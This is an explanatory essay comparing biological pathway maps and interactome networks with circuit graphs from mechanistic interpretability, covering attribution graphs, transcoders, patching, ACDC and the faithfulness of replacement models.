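# Network diagrams in systems biology and circuit explanations of neural networks

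## What do pathway maps and neural network circuit graphs depict?

A pathway map is a diagram of known molecular reactions or regulatory steps inside a living cell. Biologists build these maps from laboratory experiments and have joined many of them into networks with thousands of molecules. A circuit graph is a diagram of an artificial neural network, the kind of program behind today's language models. Its nodes are parts of the network, and its edges are influences between those parts. Circuit graphs come from mechanistic interpretability, a field that studies how trained networks compute their outputs. Researchers in this field, like biologists, need diagrams because nobody designed the mechanism they study. Developers choose a training procedure, which sets the millions or billions of numbers, called weights, that determine what the network does.

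### Nodes, edges and diagrams of the cell

Mathematicians call a drawing like this a graph. The dots are nodes, the lines between them are edges, and any selection of nodes and edges from a graph is a subgraph. Pandey, Ghiassian and Loscalzo (2025), in *Network-based precision medicine and systems pharmacology*, explain what an edge can show. An undirected edge shows only that two nodes are connected, for instance that two proteins bind to each other. A directed edge is drawn as an arrow and shows which node acts on the other. An edge can also carry a weight, a number for the strength or quality of the connection. In a graph of signalling molecules and the receptors they attach to, the weight might be how tightly each pair binds.

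Many of the arrows in biology stand for gene regulation. A gene is a stretch of DNA with the instructions for making a protein. The cell makes the protein by copying the gene into RNA and then translating the RNA. According to the US National Cancer Institute's entry *transcription factor*, proteins called transcription factors bind to nearby DNA and help control when and how genes turn on or off, which changes the production of RNA and then of protein. Suppose protein A is a transcription factor that binds next to the gene for protein B. If this speeds up the copying, the cell makes more B, and a biologist draws an arrow from A to B. If it blocks the copying, the cell makes less B, and the line usually ends in a flat bar. A single line thus stands for a sequence of physical events. Protein B may be a transcription factor too, so the arrows can form chains, and a chain can loop back to the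 gene where it began.

Four diagrams come up again and again, and their nodes and edges do not mean the same things.

| Diagram | Nodes | Edges | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metabolic pathway | Small molecules | Directed: a reaction turns one molecule into another, usually with the help of an enzyme | Cells break food down into energy molecules |
| Signalling pathway | Mostly proteins | Directed: one molecule activates or inhibits the next | A chemical signal at the cell surface sets off a relay of proteins, and the cell moves |
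| Gene regulatory network | Genes and transcription factors | Directed: one raises or lowers the production of the other | Protein A turns on the gene for protein B |
| Protein interaction network | Proteins | Undirected: two proteins bind | Two proteins form a complex |

An enzyme belongs to an edge in the first diagram, but a protein is a node in the second. *Challenges and Limitations of Biological Network Analysis* explains that programs that align one metabolic pathway with another do not work on signalling or regulatory pathways, because the same symbols stand for different things. The cell itself has no divisions between these kinds of pathway. The overview that opens *Modeling formalisms in Systems Biology* describes a chain of events that crosses three of the four diagrams: an outside signal travels down a relay of proteins and activates genes, the genes yield new proteins, and some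 of those proteins are enzymes that run the metabolism.

Biologists also choose how much detail to keep. *Topology of molecular interaction networks* shows two versions of the same signalling relay, the MAPK/ERK pathway. One has several kinds of node and some interactions that involve more than two molecules. The other is a plain graph in which every node is a protein and every edge joins exactly two proteins. The detailed version suits somebody studying that one relay. Researchers accept the loss of information in the plain version when they want to search for patterns across a very large set of interactions.

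### A transformer as a graph

Interpretability researchers have themselves compared neural networks to biological systems. Chris Olah, whose group had begun to trace circuits in image-recognition networks, published a rough note called *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021). He observed that a gene regulatory network is a graph of excitation and inhibition between genes, much as a neural network is a graph of excitation and inhibition between neurons. He also raised the possibility of borrowing biologists' methods for studying network motifs, which are small recurring wiring patterns, but noted that the classic methods assume graphs with few edges, while neural networks have a great many. He advised readers to take all the analogies with "a big grain of salt". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the company that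 makes the Claude models, likened their task to that of biologists because evolution and training are both simple in principle and have both produced intricate mechanisms.

These researchers mostly study transformers, the dominant design for language models. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives a score, or logit, to every token that could come next. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information from one token position to another, and usually a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that transforms the information at each position separately.

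Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed how to see these parts as a graph. At each token position the network keeps a running total, the residual stream. Every head and every MLP takes its input from this total and adds its output back in:

*residual stream after layer L = token vector + outputs of all heads and MLPs in layers 1 to L*

Because the total is a sum, the output of a head in layer 2 is still part of it in layer 11, unless something in between has cancelled it. Every later component can therefore respond directly to every earlier one. Elhage and colleagues described the link between two components with a "virtual weight", which is the product of the matrix through which the earlier component adds to the stream and the matrix through which the later component takes input from it. When the two matrices involve nearly orthogonal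 directions in the stream, the product is close to zero and the earlier component has little direct effect on the later one.

A graph with a node for every head and MLP, and an arrow from each to every later component, is very dense. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use as a test case, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) worked with a graph of it that has about 32,000 edges. The number of edges depends more on how many layers and heads a model has than on its size. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), the graph of Pythia-410m has 81,000 edges, while the graph of Pythia-1b, a larger model with fewer layers and heads, has only 10,000. The number also depends on what the researcher chooses as nodes, which may be whole heads, single neurons, or a separate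 copy of each component for every token position. Unlike the arrows in a gene regulatory network, these arrows never form loops, because the computation for each new token runs once from the first layer to the last.

### Features and replacement models

Heads and MLPs make awkward nodes because each performs many unrelated functions. Single neurons are smaller but not much better, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over many of them. Researchers have therefore looked for better units in the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an input. They use the term "feature" for a direction or learned unit in the activations that responds to a recognisable property of the input or output, such as a mention of Texas.

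To find features, researchers train a second network to act as a sparse dictionary. It learns a long list of directions and rebuilds each activation vector as a weighted sum of just a few of them. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and the use of many directions at once. The most common type, the sparse autoencoder, rebuilds the same vector it receives. It can show which features are present at one point in the network, but not how the network gets from that point to the next. To capture that step, a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, again using a few active features, so it can replace the MLP. People or other language models then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

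In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a variant called a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They replaced the MLPs with these features to build a replacement model, a more readable approximation of the original. For an 18-layer test model, their largest replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of a varied set of prompts. To study a single prompt, they corrected the remaining differences by adding "error nodes", which hold whatever the transcoder missed and have no interpretation. They also copied the original's attention patterns, which determine how much each head draws on each earlier token.

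Ameisen and colleagues use this corrected version to compute an attribution graph, which is a circuit graph for a single prompt. Its nodes are mostly features, and its edges are computed contributions of one feature to another. Even a short prompt can yield millions of edges, so they prune the graph. Their default settings typically remove nine in ten nodes and reduce the behaviour that the graph accounts for by a fifth. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph includes the information that a head moved between tokens but not why the head attended to those tokens.

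### Ablation, patching and the search for circuits

To test an arrow, a researcher has to interfere with the network. Much of this work has used one small exercise in grammar, the indirect object identification task, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied in GPT-2 small. The network receives a sentence such as this:

*When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to*

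The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the likely wrong answer is "John", the subject. Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and scored the network by its logit difference, the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". Over 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. This test is lenient because it ignores every other possible next word; the network gave the right name an average probability of 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used the same task and model, which reached 79.7% accuracy, and studied the model's mixture of successes and failures.

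To test whether a certain attention head carries the name "Mary" to the end of the sentence, researchers can ablate the head, which means removing its contribution or replacing it with a neutral value, and measure the change in the logit difference. The simplest neutral value is zero, but Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later components depend on the head's average output as a kind of constant. They instead used the head's average output over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". This average retains the information that the head is passing on a name but removes the information about which name it is.

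Patching is more specific. The researcher runs the network on the sentence about Alice, Bob and Carol and saves the head's output. The researcher then runs the network on the sentence about Mary and John, replacing the head's output with the saved one, and everything after the head recalculates. If the logit difference falls from 3.5 to 1.0 (invented figures), the head's effect is 2.5. If the difference stays at 3.5, then however active the head was, either it was irrelevant to the choice of name or other parts made up for the change. Path patching applies the same substitution to a single edge, so one chosen later component receives the saved output and the others receive the original.

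Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the output and isolate a circuit, a subgraph said to carry out a particular behaviour. The circuit has 26 attention heads. Roughly, some detect that "John" occurs twice, others turn the attention of later heads away from "John", and the last ones copy the remaining name to the output.

The search took a lot of manual work, so Conmy and colleagues automated it with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). The researcher supplies prompts that show the behaviour, matching prompts that do not, and a threshold. ACDC starts at the output and moves back through the graph edge by edge. At each edge, it substitutes the activation from the matching prompt and checks how much further the predictions drift from those of the full network. It measures this drift by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability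 distributions differ, and deletes the edge only if the drift grows by less than the threshold. Conmy and colleagues tried this on prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

The output of such a search depends on the researcher's choices. Conmy and colleagues found it very sensitive to the choice of matching prompts, and in one case even the order in which ACDC visited the edges changed the result. ACDC is also slow because it needs a separate run of the network for every edge. Quicker methods use gradients to estimate the importance of all edges at once, but they can be less accurate. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared circuits of equal size in models with more than 160 million parameters. Circuits from one gradient method recovered 2–15% of the full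 model's accuracy, compared with 79–99% for ACDC. Researchers still have to work out what the parts of a subgraph do, whichever method finds it.

### Which parts were active, and what happens if one changes

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A correct list of the features active at that moment would include some for Dallas, Texas, capitals and Austin, but it could fit different computations. The network might first get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, with the Texas features active but contributing nothing to the answer.

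The attribution graph that Lindsey and colleagues computed has a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin, alongside a more direct shortcut. The path through Texas implies that replacing Texas with another state should change the answer to a different capital, a prediction that a list of active features would not support. To test it, they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features, which they had identified with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento".

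Doctors face the same difference when they look for drug targets. They cannot tell which molecule to block from a list of those that are unusually active in a tumour. In chronic myeloid leukaemia, they did find the right target. According to a 2020 fact sheet on biological pathways from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), a single genetic fault makes the cell produce a defective protein that drives its growth, and the drug imatinib, which binds to that protein, brought dramatic results for many patients. For most other cancers, the search for a single target has failed because different mutations can lead to the same disease in different patients.

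One test of a pathway map or a circuit graph is whether a reader can use it to predict what would happen if a part were different. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) includes a demanding version of this test in its definition of understanding. By that definition, people understand a network's decisions when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict what it will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal such as controlling it. Philosophers of science have stricter and more detailed theories of explanation, but this working test is enough to identify a redescription, which restates what a system did in terms of its parts without supporting any new inference about what it would do.

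## What does an arrow in the diagram mean?

In the oldest pathway maps, an arrow had one meaning, a chemical conversion. Biology textbooks carried diagrams of molecular processes as early as 1949, according to *RuleBender*, a paper on software for modelling cells. In the following decades, the biochemists Donald Nicholson and Gerhard Michal drew wall charts of metabolism by hand. On such a chart, the arrow from glucose to glucose-6-phosphate means that the cell attaches a phosphate group to glucose. The label beside it, hexokinase, is the name of the enzyme that speeds up the reaction. Anyone can check the arrow by counting atoms, because every carbon atom that enters the reaction must also leave it.

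### From conversion to influence

Biologists kept the arrow when they began to draw signalling pathways, but its old meaning no longer fitted. A receptor that detects a hormone changes what the next protein in the relay does, rather than turning into that protein. According to *Presenting and exploring biological pathways with PathVisio*, an arrow in a textbook-style drawing can mean stimulation, transport to another compartment of the cell, or just an interaction between two proteins.

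In *The Process Diagram*, Kitano, Matsuoka and colleagues use a typical drawing of the MAPK relay to show how much the reader has to supply. The protein Ras helps bring the protein Raf to the cell membrane, where two other proteins activate it, but most people would take the arrow from Ras to Raf to mean that Ras activates Raf. The arrows from ERK to the proteins RSK and c-Myc do stand for activation, but someone who did not know these molecules could equally suppose that ERK is a complex that splits into RSK and c-Myc. Another arrow, from RSK to RSK, means that RSK moves into the nucleus.

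An arrow's meaning also depends on the experiment behind it. A geneticist who disables protein A and finds that protein B stops working may draw an arrow from A to B. That arrow means "A is needed for B", and there may be any number of unknown steps in between. A biochemist who mixes purified A and B in a tube and sees A attach a phosphate to B may draw the same arrow. In this case it means that A can act on B directly, though the two may never meet in a living cell.

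The best-known complaint about such diagrams is a parody by the biologist Yuri Lazebnik. *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (Lazebnik, 2002) imagines how his colleagues would repair a broken transistor radio. They would buy many working radios of the same model, open them, and sort the parts by shape and colour. Then they would remove parts one at a time, or damage the radios at random, and listen for the effect. A lucky researcher would find a wire whose removal stops the music and give it an important-sounding name. The team would eventually have a diagram of named parts joined by arrows, but the radio might still not play, because the fault could be an adjustable part that is set wrongly but looks the same as in a working radio.

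An electronic engineer's diagram of the same radio gives the type and value of every part, so the engineer can calculate what changing one of them would do. Lazebnik wanted biologists to adopt a similarly formal and quantitative language, because their symbols were ambiguous and their diagrams had no numbers. Standard notation can remove the ambiguity, but it does not necessarily add the numbers.

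### Kohn's map, the databases and a standard notation

By then Kurt Kohn, of the US National Cancer Institute, had already tried to standardize the symbols. In 1999 he published a molecular interaction map of cell-cycle control and DNA repair in mammals, with separate symbols for processes such as binding, chemical modification, stimulation and inhibition. *Challenges for automatically extracting molecular interactions from full-text articles* counts 115 molecules and 203 interactions in the cell-cycle part alone. Each interaction has a key to a note in which Kohn describes the evidence and cites its sources, so a reader can trace a line on the map to an experiment. Kitano and colleagues pointed out that no software could draw these maps efficiently and that the maps do not show the order of events.

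Large databases replaced the wall charts. KEGG, the Kyoto Encyclopedia of Genes and Genomes, includes manually drawn maps of metabolic, signalling, disease and other pathways. Its arrows stand for conversions in the metabolic maps and mostly for influences in the signalling maps. The curators of Reactome, another large database, chose a more uniform scheme in which signalling events are also reactions, with input and output molecules.

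Kitano and colleagues made a similar choice in their notation. They reserved the arrow for a change in a molecule's state and used other line endings for whatever promotes or blocks the change. Their reason is clearest for MPF, a protein complex that drives cell division. One enzyme attaches phosphates to MPF at two sites and another attaches one at a third site, but MPF remains inactive. It becomes active only when a further enzyme, Cdc25, removes the phosphates from the first two sites. If arrows meant activation, the diagram could show only the Cdc25 step and would leave out the earlier ones that prepare the complex.

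A group of biochemists, modellers and computer scientists began work on a common standard in 2005 and published the Systems Biology Graphical Notation (SBGN) in 2009. They had found one cell-cycle chart in which the same symbol had eight meanings. They concluded that no single kind of diagram would serve every purpose, so they defined three languages.

| Language | What a box stands for | What a line stands for | Main cost |
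|---|---|---|---|
| Process description | A molecule in one particular state | Taking part in a process, or controlling it | The number of boxes grows very quickly |
| Entity relationship | A molecule, drawn once | A rule about how one molecule affects another's behaviour | The order of events is missing |
| Activity flow | An activity of a molecule | A positive or negative influence | The biochemistry is missing |

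In one step of the MAPK relay, the enzyme MEK attaches a phosphate group to ERK. A process description diagram shows ERK without the phosphate in one box and ERK with it in another. A small square between them represents the process. A line joins plain ERK to the square, an arrow leads from the square to phosphorylated ERK, and a line ending in a circle runs from MEK to the square. This means that the two boxes are the same protein in two states and that MEK promotes the change without being used up. It does not imply that phosphorylated ERK is more active.

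In an activity flow diagram, the same author draws an arrow from a box for MEK's activity to a box for ERK's activity to claim that MEK's activity increases ERK's. That claim would still be true if MEK turned out to work through an unknown intermediate, or to move ERK instead of modifying it, but the process description would be wrong in both cases.

The extra detail makes process description diagrams larger and inhibitors harder to spot. ERK actually has two sites where MEK attaches phosphates, so it needs four boxes, and a protein with ten such sites would need 1,024. When the drug U0126 binds to MEK, process description simply shows the two forming a complex. The reader has to infer that this inhibits MEK by leaving less of it free to act on ERK. Activity flow shows the inhibition directly, with a barred line from U0126 to MEK.

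Entity relationship diagrams avoid the explosion of boxes because each relationship stands independently of the others. Le Novère (2009), in *The Entity Relationships of SBGN*, suggested thinking of each relationship as one conclusion of an experiment or article. But a reader cannot follow events through time in these diagrams, as *Automated inference of Boolean models from molecular interaction maps using CaSQ* notes in its comparison of SBGN's three languages. In slides for a CellML workshop (2009), SBGN's developers listed activity flow as "ambiguous" and the other two languages as "unambiguous".

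People have also given the standard's symbols new meanings. *HIDmap*, a map of how the human immune system develops, uses an adapted version of activity flow. Its transport arrow stands for the migration of whole cells, its state-transition arrow for one cell type developing into another, and its positive-influence arrow for a cell producing a marker molecule. The map comes with a key, but a reader who relied on the standard alone would mistake a migrating cell for a transported molecule.

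### Pathways and mechanisms

Biologists sometimes leave out biochemistry deliberately, because of what they want to explain. Lauren Ross, a philosopher of science, argues in *Causal Concepts in Biology* (2021) that biologists use "pathway" and "mechanism" for different things. A pathway is a sequence of causal steps along which something flows, such as carbon through metabolism or a signal through a relay of proteins. Biologists who describe a pathway want to show what connects to what, so they leave out most of how each step works, and they often compare pathways to roads. A mechanism consists of parts whose detailed interactions produce the behaviour of a whole, and biologists usually compare it to a machine. They look for a mechanism by breaking a system down into its parts, and for a pathway by tracing connections outwards from something of interest.

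On a metabolic chart, the route from glucose to its products is a pathway. The mechanism of one step in that route includes how hexokinase closes around a glucose molecule and holds it next to a source of phosphate. Ross does not regard the pathway as an unfinished mechanism. A doctor who wants to know which substances will build up when an enzyme is missing needs to know the route, and knowing the enzyme's shape helps little.

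Attribution graphs are more like pathways in this sense. They trace contributions from the words of a prompt to the predicted next word, showing which features feed into which others. The original method does not explain what happens inside a step, such as how an attention head came to attend to a particular word.

### How an edge in an attribution graph gets its number

Biologists have to infer influences from experiments, but interpretability researchers can compute them, so an arrow in an attribution graph has an exact definition. The difficulty is finding a definition that divides up the computation sensibly. If a neuron becomes active only when two inputs arrive together, for example, no obvious rule assigns each input a share of the neuron's activity. This problem disappears if the influences between nodes are linear, meaning that each source contributes in proportion to its own activation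 and the contributions add up.

Three parts of a transformer are not linear in this way: the MLPs, the attention patterns, and the normalisation steps, which rescale the residual stream before a layer uses it. Transcoders deal with the MLPs. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used them to trace circuits through MLPs and split each connection into an input-dependent term and an input-independent term. Ameisen and colleagues extended the approach to cross-layer transcoders. They held the attention patterns and the normalisation scaling factors constant, at their values from the original model's run on the prompt. Only the features remain non-linear, because each stays off below a threshold.

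They could then define the edge from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t*:

*edge from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t*

The weight of the edge from *s* to *t* is calculated from the vectors that *s* adds to the residual stream. The calculation follows these vectors along every route to *t* that does not pass through another feature, either straight along the stream or through attention heads with their recorded patterns. It then measures how well what arrives lines up with the direction to which *t* responds. The weights of all the edges into *t* add up to its total input, and *t* is active if that total exceeds its threshold.

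In a small example with invented numbers, feature A has an activation of 2.0 and feeds feature B, which has a threshold of 1.0. Both features feed C, the logit of some next word.

| Edge | Activation of source | Weight | Value of edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| B to C | 3.0 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| A to C | 2.0 | −0.2 | −0.4 |

B's total input is 3.0, which is above its threshold, so its activation is also 3.0. C receives 2.4 from B and −0.4 directly from A, for a total of 2.0. If A falls to zero, B receives nothing and switches off, and C falls from 2.0 to zero. A therefore makes the word more likely overall, even though its direct edge to C is negative. You can't predict the effect of removing A from the sign of that edge alone.

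To predict the effect of removing (ablating) a feature, a researcher has to follow all the paths from it. Ameisen and colleagues scored each feature by its combined influence on the output along every path, and this score predicted the effect of ablation better than the direct edges did. For pairs of features, the rank correlation between the influence in the graph and the measured effect of ablating the earlier feature was 0.72, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical.

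The weights can also be used to draw one diagram for all prompts. The part of a connection that runs directly along the residual stream has the same weight on every prompt, and only the activation changes. Ameisen and colleagues tried this and found interference. Millions of features share the stream, so almost every pair has some weight between them, including pairs that are never active together. When they listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, many led to features with no clear relation to games. The list made more sense after they also accounted for how often two features are active together. Because that frequency is measured on a sample of text, an arrow in the corrected diagram depends on the sample as well as on the network.

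### Edges from ablation and patching

An edge from path patching, like those in the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, measures how much the model's answer changes when a value passed along that path is replaced with one from another prompt. The result therefore depends on which other prompt is used, and it includes everything that the later layers do in response to the replacement. An edge in an attribution graph needs no second prompt and measures only the contribution to the target node.

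An attribution edge is somewhat like an arrow on a metabolic chart, because the contributions into a node must add up to its total input, much as the atoms in a reaction must balance. A patching edge is closer to a geneticist's "is needed for", and it has the same weakness. A part can contribute a great deal and still seem unnecessary if something else takes over when it is removed.

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues had to change the input to about 3–10% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's attention heads at once to stop the model from repeating a name. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many. They suspect that some heads normally compensate when others stop attending to the name. A graph drawn from a single run without interventions would show the contributions of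 the active heads but omit these backup heads.

### Error nodes and missing attention

Error nodes account for a sizeable share of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues measured a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% in their largest transcoder for the 18-layer test model and 21.7% in their largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku. An error node has edges to later nodes but none from earlier ones, so any path traced back to it ends there. In the graph for one sample prompt, 61% of the influence on the output led back to the words of the prompt, and the rest had no traceable origin. With ordinary transcoders, which cover one layer each, the figure was 37%.

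Sometimes the errors leave a behavior unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software with scrambled letters and mixed-up capitals. The model refused, but almost every node above the scrambled words was an error node, so they could not find out what triggered the refusal. The graphs also omit inactive features by default, which matters when the model answers because something has switched off a feature that would have prevented the answer.

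Frozen attention leaves a different kind of gap. Consider this prompt:

*I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt*

Haiku continues with "Sally". The attribution graph has strong edges from the first "Sally" to the output, which mean only that the model produced "Sally" because the word appeared earlier. They don't explain why the attention heads attended to that word rather than to "visiting", which is the more interesting question. Ameisen and colleagues regarded this omission as a step backwards, because earlier methods had already explained such behaviour in much smaller models. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph likewise traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt, but didn't show how the model determined that 1945 was correct.

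Kamath and colleagues set out to fill this gap. An attention head computes a score for every pair of positions in the text. One position, called the query, is gathering information, and the other, called the key, may supply it. The score is a product of the residual streams at the two positions, with a fixed matrix in between. If each stream is a sum of features, the product expands into a sum over pairs of features:

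*attention score = sum over pairs of (activation of query feature × activation of key feature × weight of the pair) + terms for biases and errors*

For each edge, Kamath and colleagues also computed how much every head contributed to it, to find which heads to inspect. For "Aunt Sally", they found two steps. First, some heads carry the information that the preceding word was "Aunt" to the position of "Sally", where features for the name of an aunt or uncle become active. Then, at the final "Aunt", other heads attend to names, in particular the name of an aunt or uncle. When they removed those features from the key side, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts instead. In the multiple-choice case, the important heads attended to features that mark a correct answer.

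The method only partly fixes the problem. It breaks down the score for one pair of positions, but a head's attention to a position also depends on the scores of the other positions, which researchers still have to look through by hand. The method also loses some of the original formula's simplicity. The number of possible chains of heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. To avoid this, Kamath and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between neighbouring layers. Those edges run through the original MLPs, so they are no longer linear, and they may hold only for inputs very close to the prompt.

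### Same outputs, different computations

Every edge in an attribution graph describes the replacement model. It may not describe the original model, and matching outputs are weak evidence that it does. Ameisen and colleagues report a 50% match rate for the 18-layer model, but they tested only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. This excludes the easiest words, on which the two models would presumably agree more often, but also every case in which the original was wrong. When the replacement model is corrected for a single prompt, the outputs match exactly, but only because the correction guarantees it.

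*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares the problem to sorting algorithms, which can return the same sorted list after quite different steps. This informal note, which Olah described as very preliminary, gives a small example. The original network returns the absolute value of each number in a list, handling each number separately with one neuron for positive values and one for negative values. A transcoder trained on random inputs learned almost exactly this solution.

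Olah then made one input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed an extra feature, absent from the original network, that responds to that input as a whole and produces the whole answer at once. This happened because training rewards a transcoder for using few features at a time, and one memorised feature can replace three. The output on the repeated input is correct, but a graph would show the three numbers acting together when the network treats them separately.

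Olah also found a possible remedy. In the original, a small change to the first number affects only the first output, whereas the memorised feature makes each of the three outputs depend on all three numbers. When he penalised such discrepancies during training, the memorised feature disappeared, although some other features remained slightly off. He does not expect a perfect match to be desirable in a real model, where the neurons that carry one feature also carry parts of others.

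Cross-layer transcoders may have a more specific bias. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a hand-built two-layer network with four true-or-false inputs, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The first layer computes whether *a* differs from *b* and whether *c* differs from *d*, and the second layer checks whether both are true. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the network perfectly on all 16 inputs, but under enough pressure to use few features, it had no active features in the second layer. Its first layer had become a lookup table, with one feature for each of the four input combinations that make the answer true, and it sent the answer straight to the output.

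The bias comes from the training penalty, which rises with each additional active feature but rises little when an already active feature contributes to further layers. Skipping an intermediate step therefore adds less to the penalty than representing it. Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a milder version of this bias. For the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", ordinary transcoders gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features in successive layers, while the cross-layer version merged them into features in the first layer. This merging makes a graph easier to read, and it is harmless if the layers only repeat each other.

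A commenter on the toy network objected that unfaithfulness matters only where it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. The reply was that two ways of multiplying can agree on every pair of numbers and still be different computations. A clearer reason to care is that an unfaithful explanation can fail the previous section's test, which was whether a reader can predict what happens when a part changes. In the transcoder's graph, the second layer does nothing important, but the original network could no longer produce the answer if that layer's single neuron were removed.

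The evidence from real language models is indirect because nobody knows their true circuits. The same researchers trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 small. The cross-layer version often used more than three times as many features in the first layer as in later ones, while the ordinary version spread them evenly. In cross-layer graphs of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, nearly all the contributions to the output came from the first two layers. We would expect this pattern if transcoders skip steps, but merging repeated steps, which is harmless, could also produce part of it.

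Ameisen and colleagues tested their replacement model by making the same change in it and in the original model, then comparing the effects. One layer after the change, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The differences grew from layer to layer, and the sizes of the effects diverged even more than their directions. In the case studies, the predicted effects usually appeared, but the checks were coarse because the researchers changed whole groups of features at once and picked the range of layers where the change had the largest effect. A prediction about the next layer or two therefore deserves more trust than one about the far end of a long chain of arrows.

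## Why did maps of whole networks explain so little?

A reader may learn very little from a diagram with thousands of arrows, even if each arrow has a clear meaning. Biologists ran into this problem after about 2000, when new techniques let them test protein interactions in bulk. In a yeast two-hybrid screen, researchers attach one protein to each half of a transcription factor. If the proteins bind inside a yeast cell, the halves come together and switch on a gene whose activity the researchers can detect. In affinity purification, they pull one protein, the bait, out of a cell extract and identify whatever comes out with it. Biologists call the full set of physical interactions between an organism's proteins its interactome.

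In December 2003, Giot and colleagues published a draft map of the fruit fly interactome with 7,048 proteins and 20,405 interactions. When they kept only the higher-confidence interactions, 4,679 proteins and 4,780 interactions remained. Luís Amaral recalled in a 2008 commentary, *A truer measure of our ignorance*, that some commentators had hailed the project as the "dawn of systems biology". Neither this study nor similar ones, on species from bacteria to humans, had estimated the size of the whole interactome, Amaral pointed out, so nobody could tell how much a map missed.

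Amaral was introducing a paper that supplied the number. Stumpf, Thorne and colleagues (2008), in *Estimating the size of the human interactome*, reasoned that a screen finds an interaction only if it includes both partners. A screen of half of an organism's proteins, chosen at random, can therefore find only about a quarter of the interactions. For an organism with *N* proteins and a map with *n* of them, this gives:

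*estimated interactions = interactions in the map × N(N − 1) / n(n − 1)*

The fly data gave an estimate of about 75,500 interactions, so the draft map had found roughly 27% of them even if every interaction it reported was real. The estimate for humans was about 650,000, while the two large screens of the time had found about 2,500 and 3,100, each less than 0.5% of the total. The formula fails when researchers pick proteins that belong together. For example, it gave an estimate of 2.5 million interactions when applied to a study of 362 fly proteins involved in cell regulation.

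The maps kept growing. BioGRID, a database of published interactions, contained 157,123 genetic and physical interactions in 2006 and 638,453 in 2013. *Systematic curation of protein and genetic interaction data for computable biology* shows the 2006 and 2013 versions side by side under the heading "Growth of the interaction hairball". Biologists call a network drawing a hairball when it is too dense to read.

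A map of a whole network can have three separate faults: its edges may be wrong or missing, it may be unreadable, and it may lack an explanation of what the edges do.

### Wrong and missing edges

Early maps of the yeast interactome agreed poorly with one another. *Comparative assessment of large-scale data sets* counted about 80,000 interactions from high-throughput methods, but only about 2,400 had support from more than one method.

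Two decades later, the yeast map has both too many edges and too few. *Experimental assessment of AI-based interactome mapping* (Lambourne, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) reports about 200,000 protein pairs in public databases, although yeast is estimated to have only 20,000 to 40,000 interactions. Methods related to affinity purification produced 83% of the pairs, and they generally cannot distinguish two proteins that touch from two that belong to the same large complex. When the team tested samples in the laboratory, the data sets that supply most of the published pairs scored closer to random pairs than to known interactions. The data sets that passed contain 9,817 interactions, or 25–50% of the estimated total.

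A gap in the map is weak evidence that two proteins do not bind. The main test that Lambourne and colleagues used detected only 22% of a reference set of known interactions, and *Precision Medicine Through Network Language*, a 2026 review, puts the known share of human protein interactions below 20%. Gaps also tend to be more common among less-studied proteins. According to *State of the interactomes*, 99% of human protein-coding genes appear in at least one interaction map, but the number of maps that include a gene has a rank correlation of 0.80 with the number of citations to work on it.

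### Unreadable drawings

Most network drawings come from algorithms that pull connected nodes together and push others apart. *Hive Plots* (Krzywinski, 2010), a set of slides on network drawing, shows that the same human protein network looks quite different under different algorithms. Even an identical drawing is hard to recognise after a random rotation. In one published map of 6,726 interactions, the yellow nodes form bands, which the mapmakers described in the caption as an artefact of the layout.

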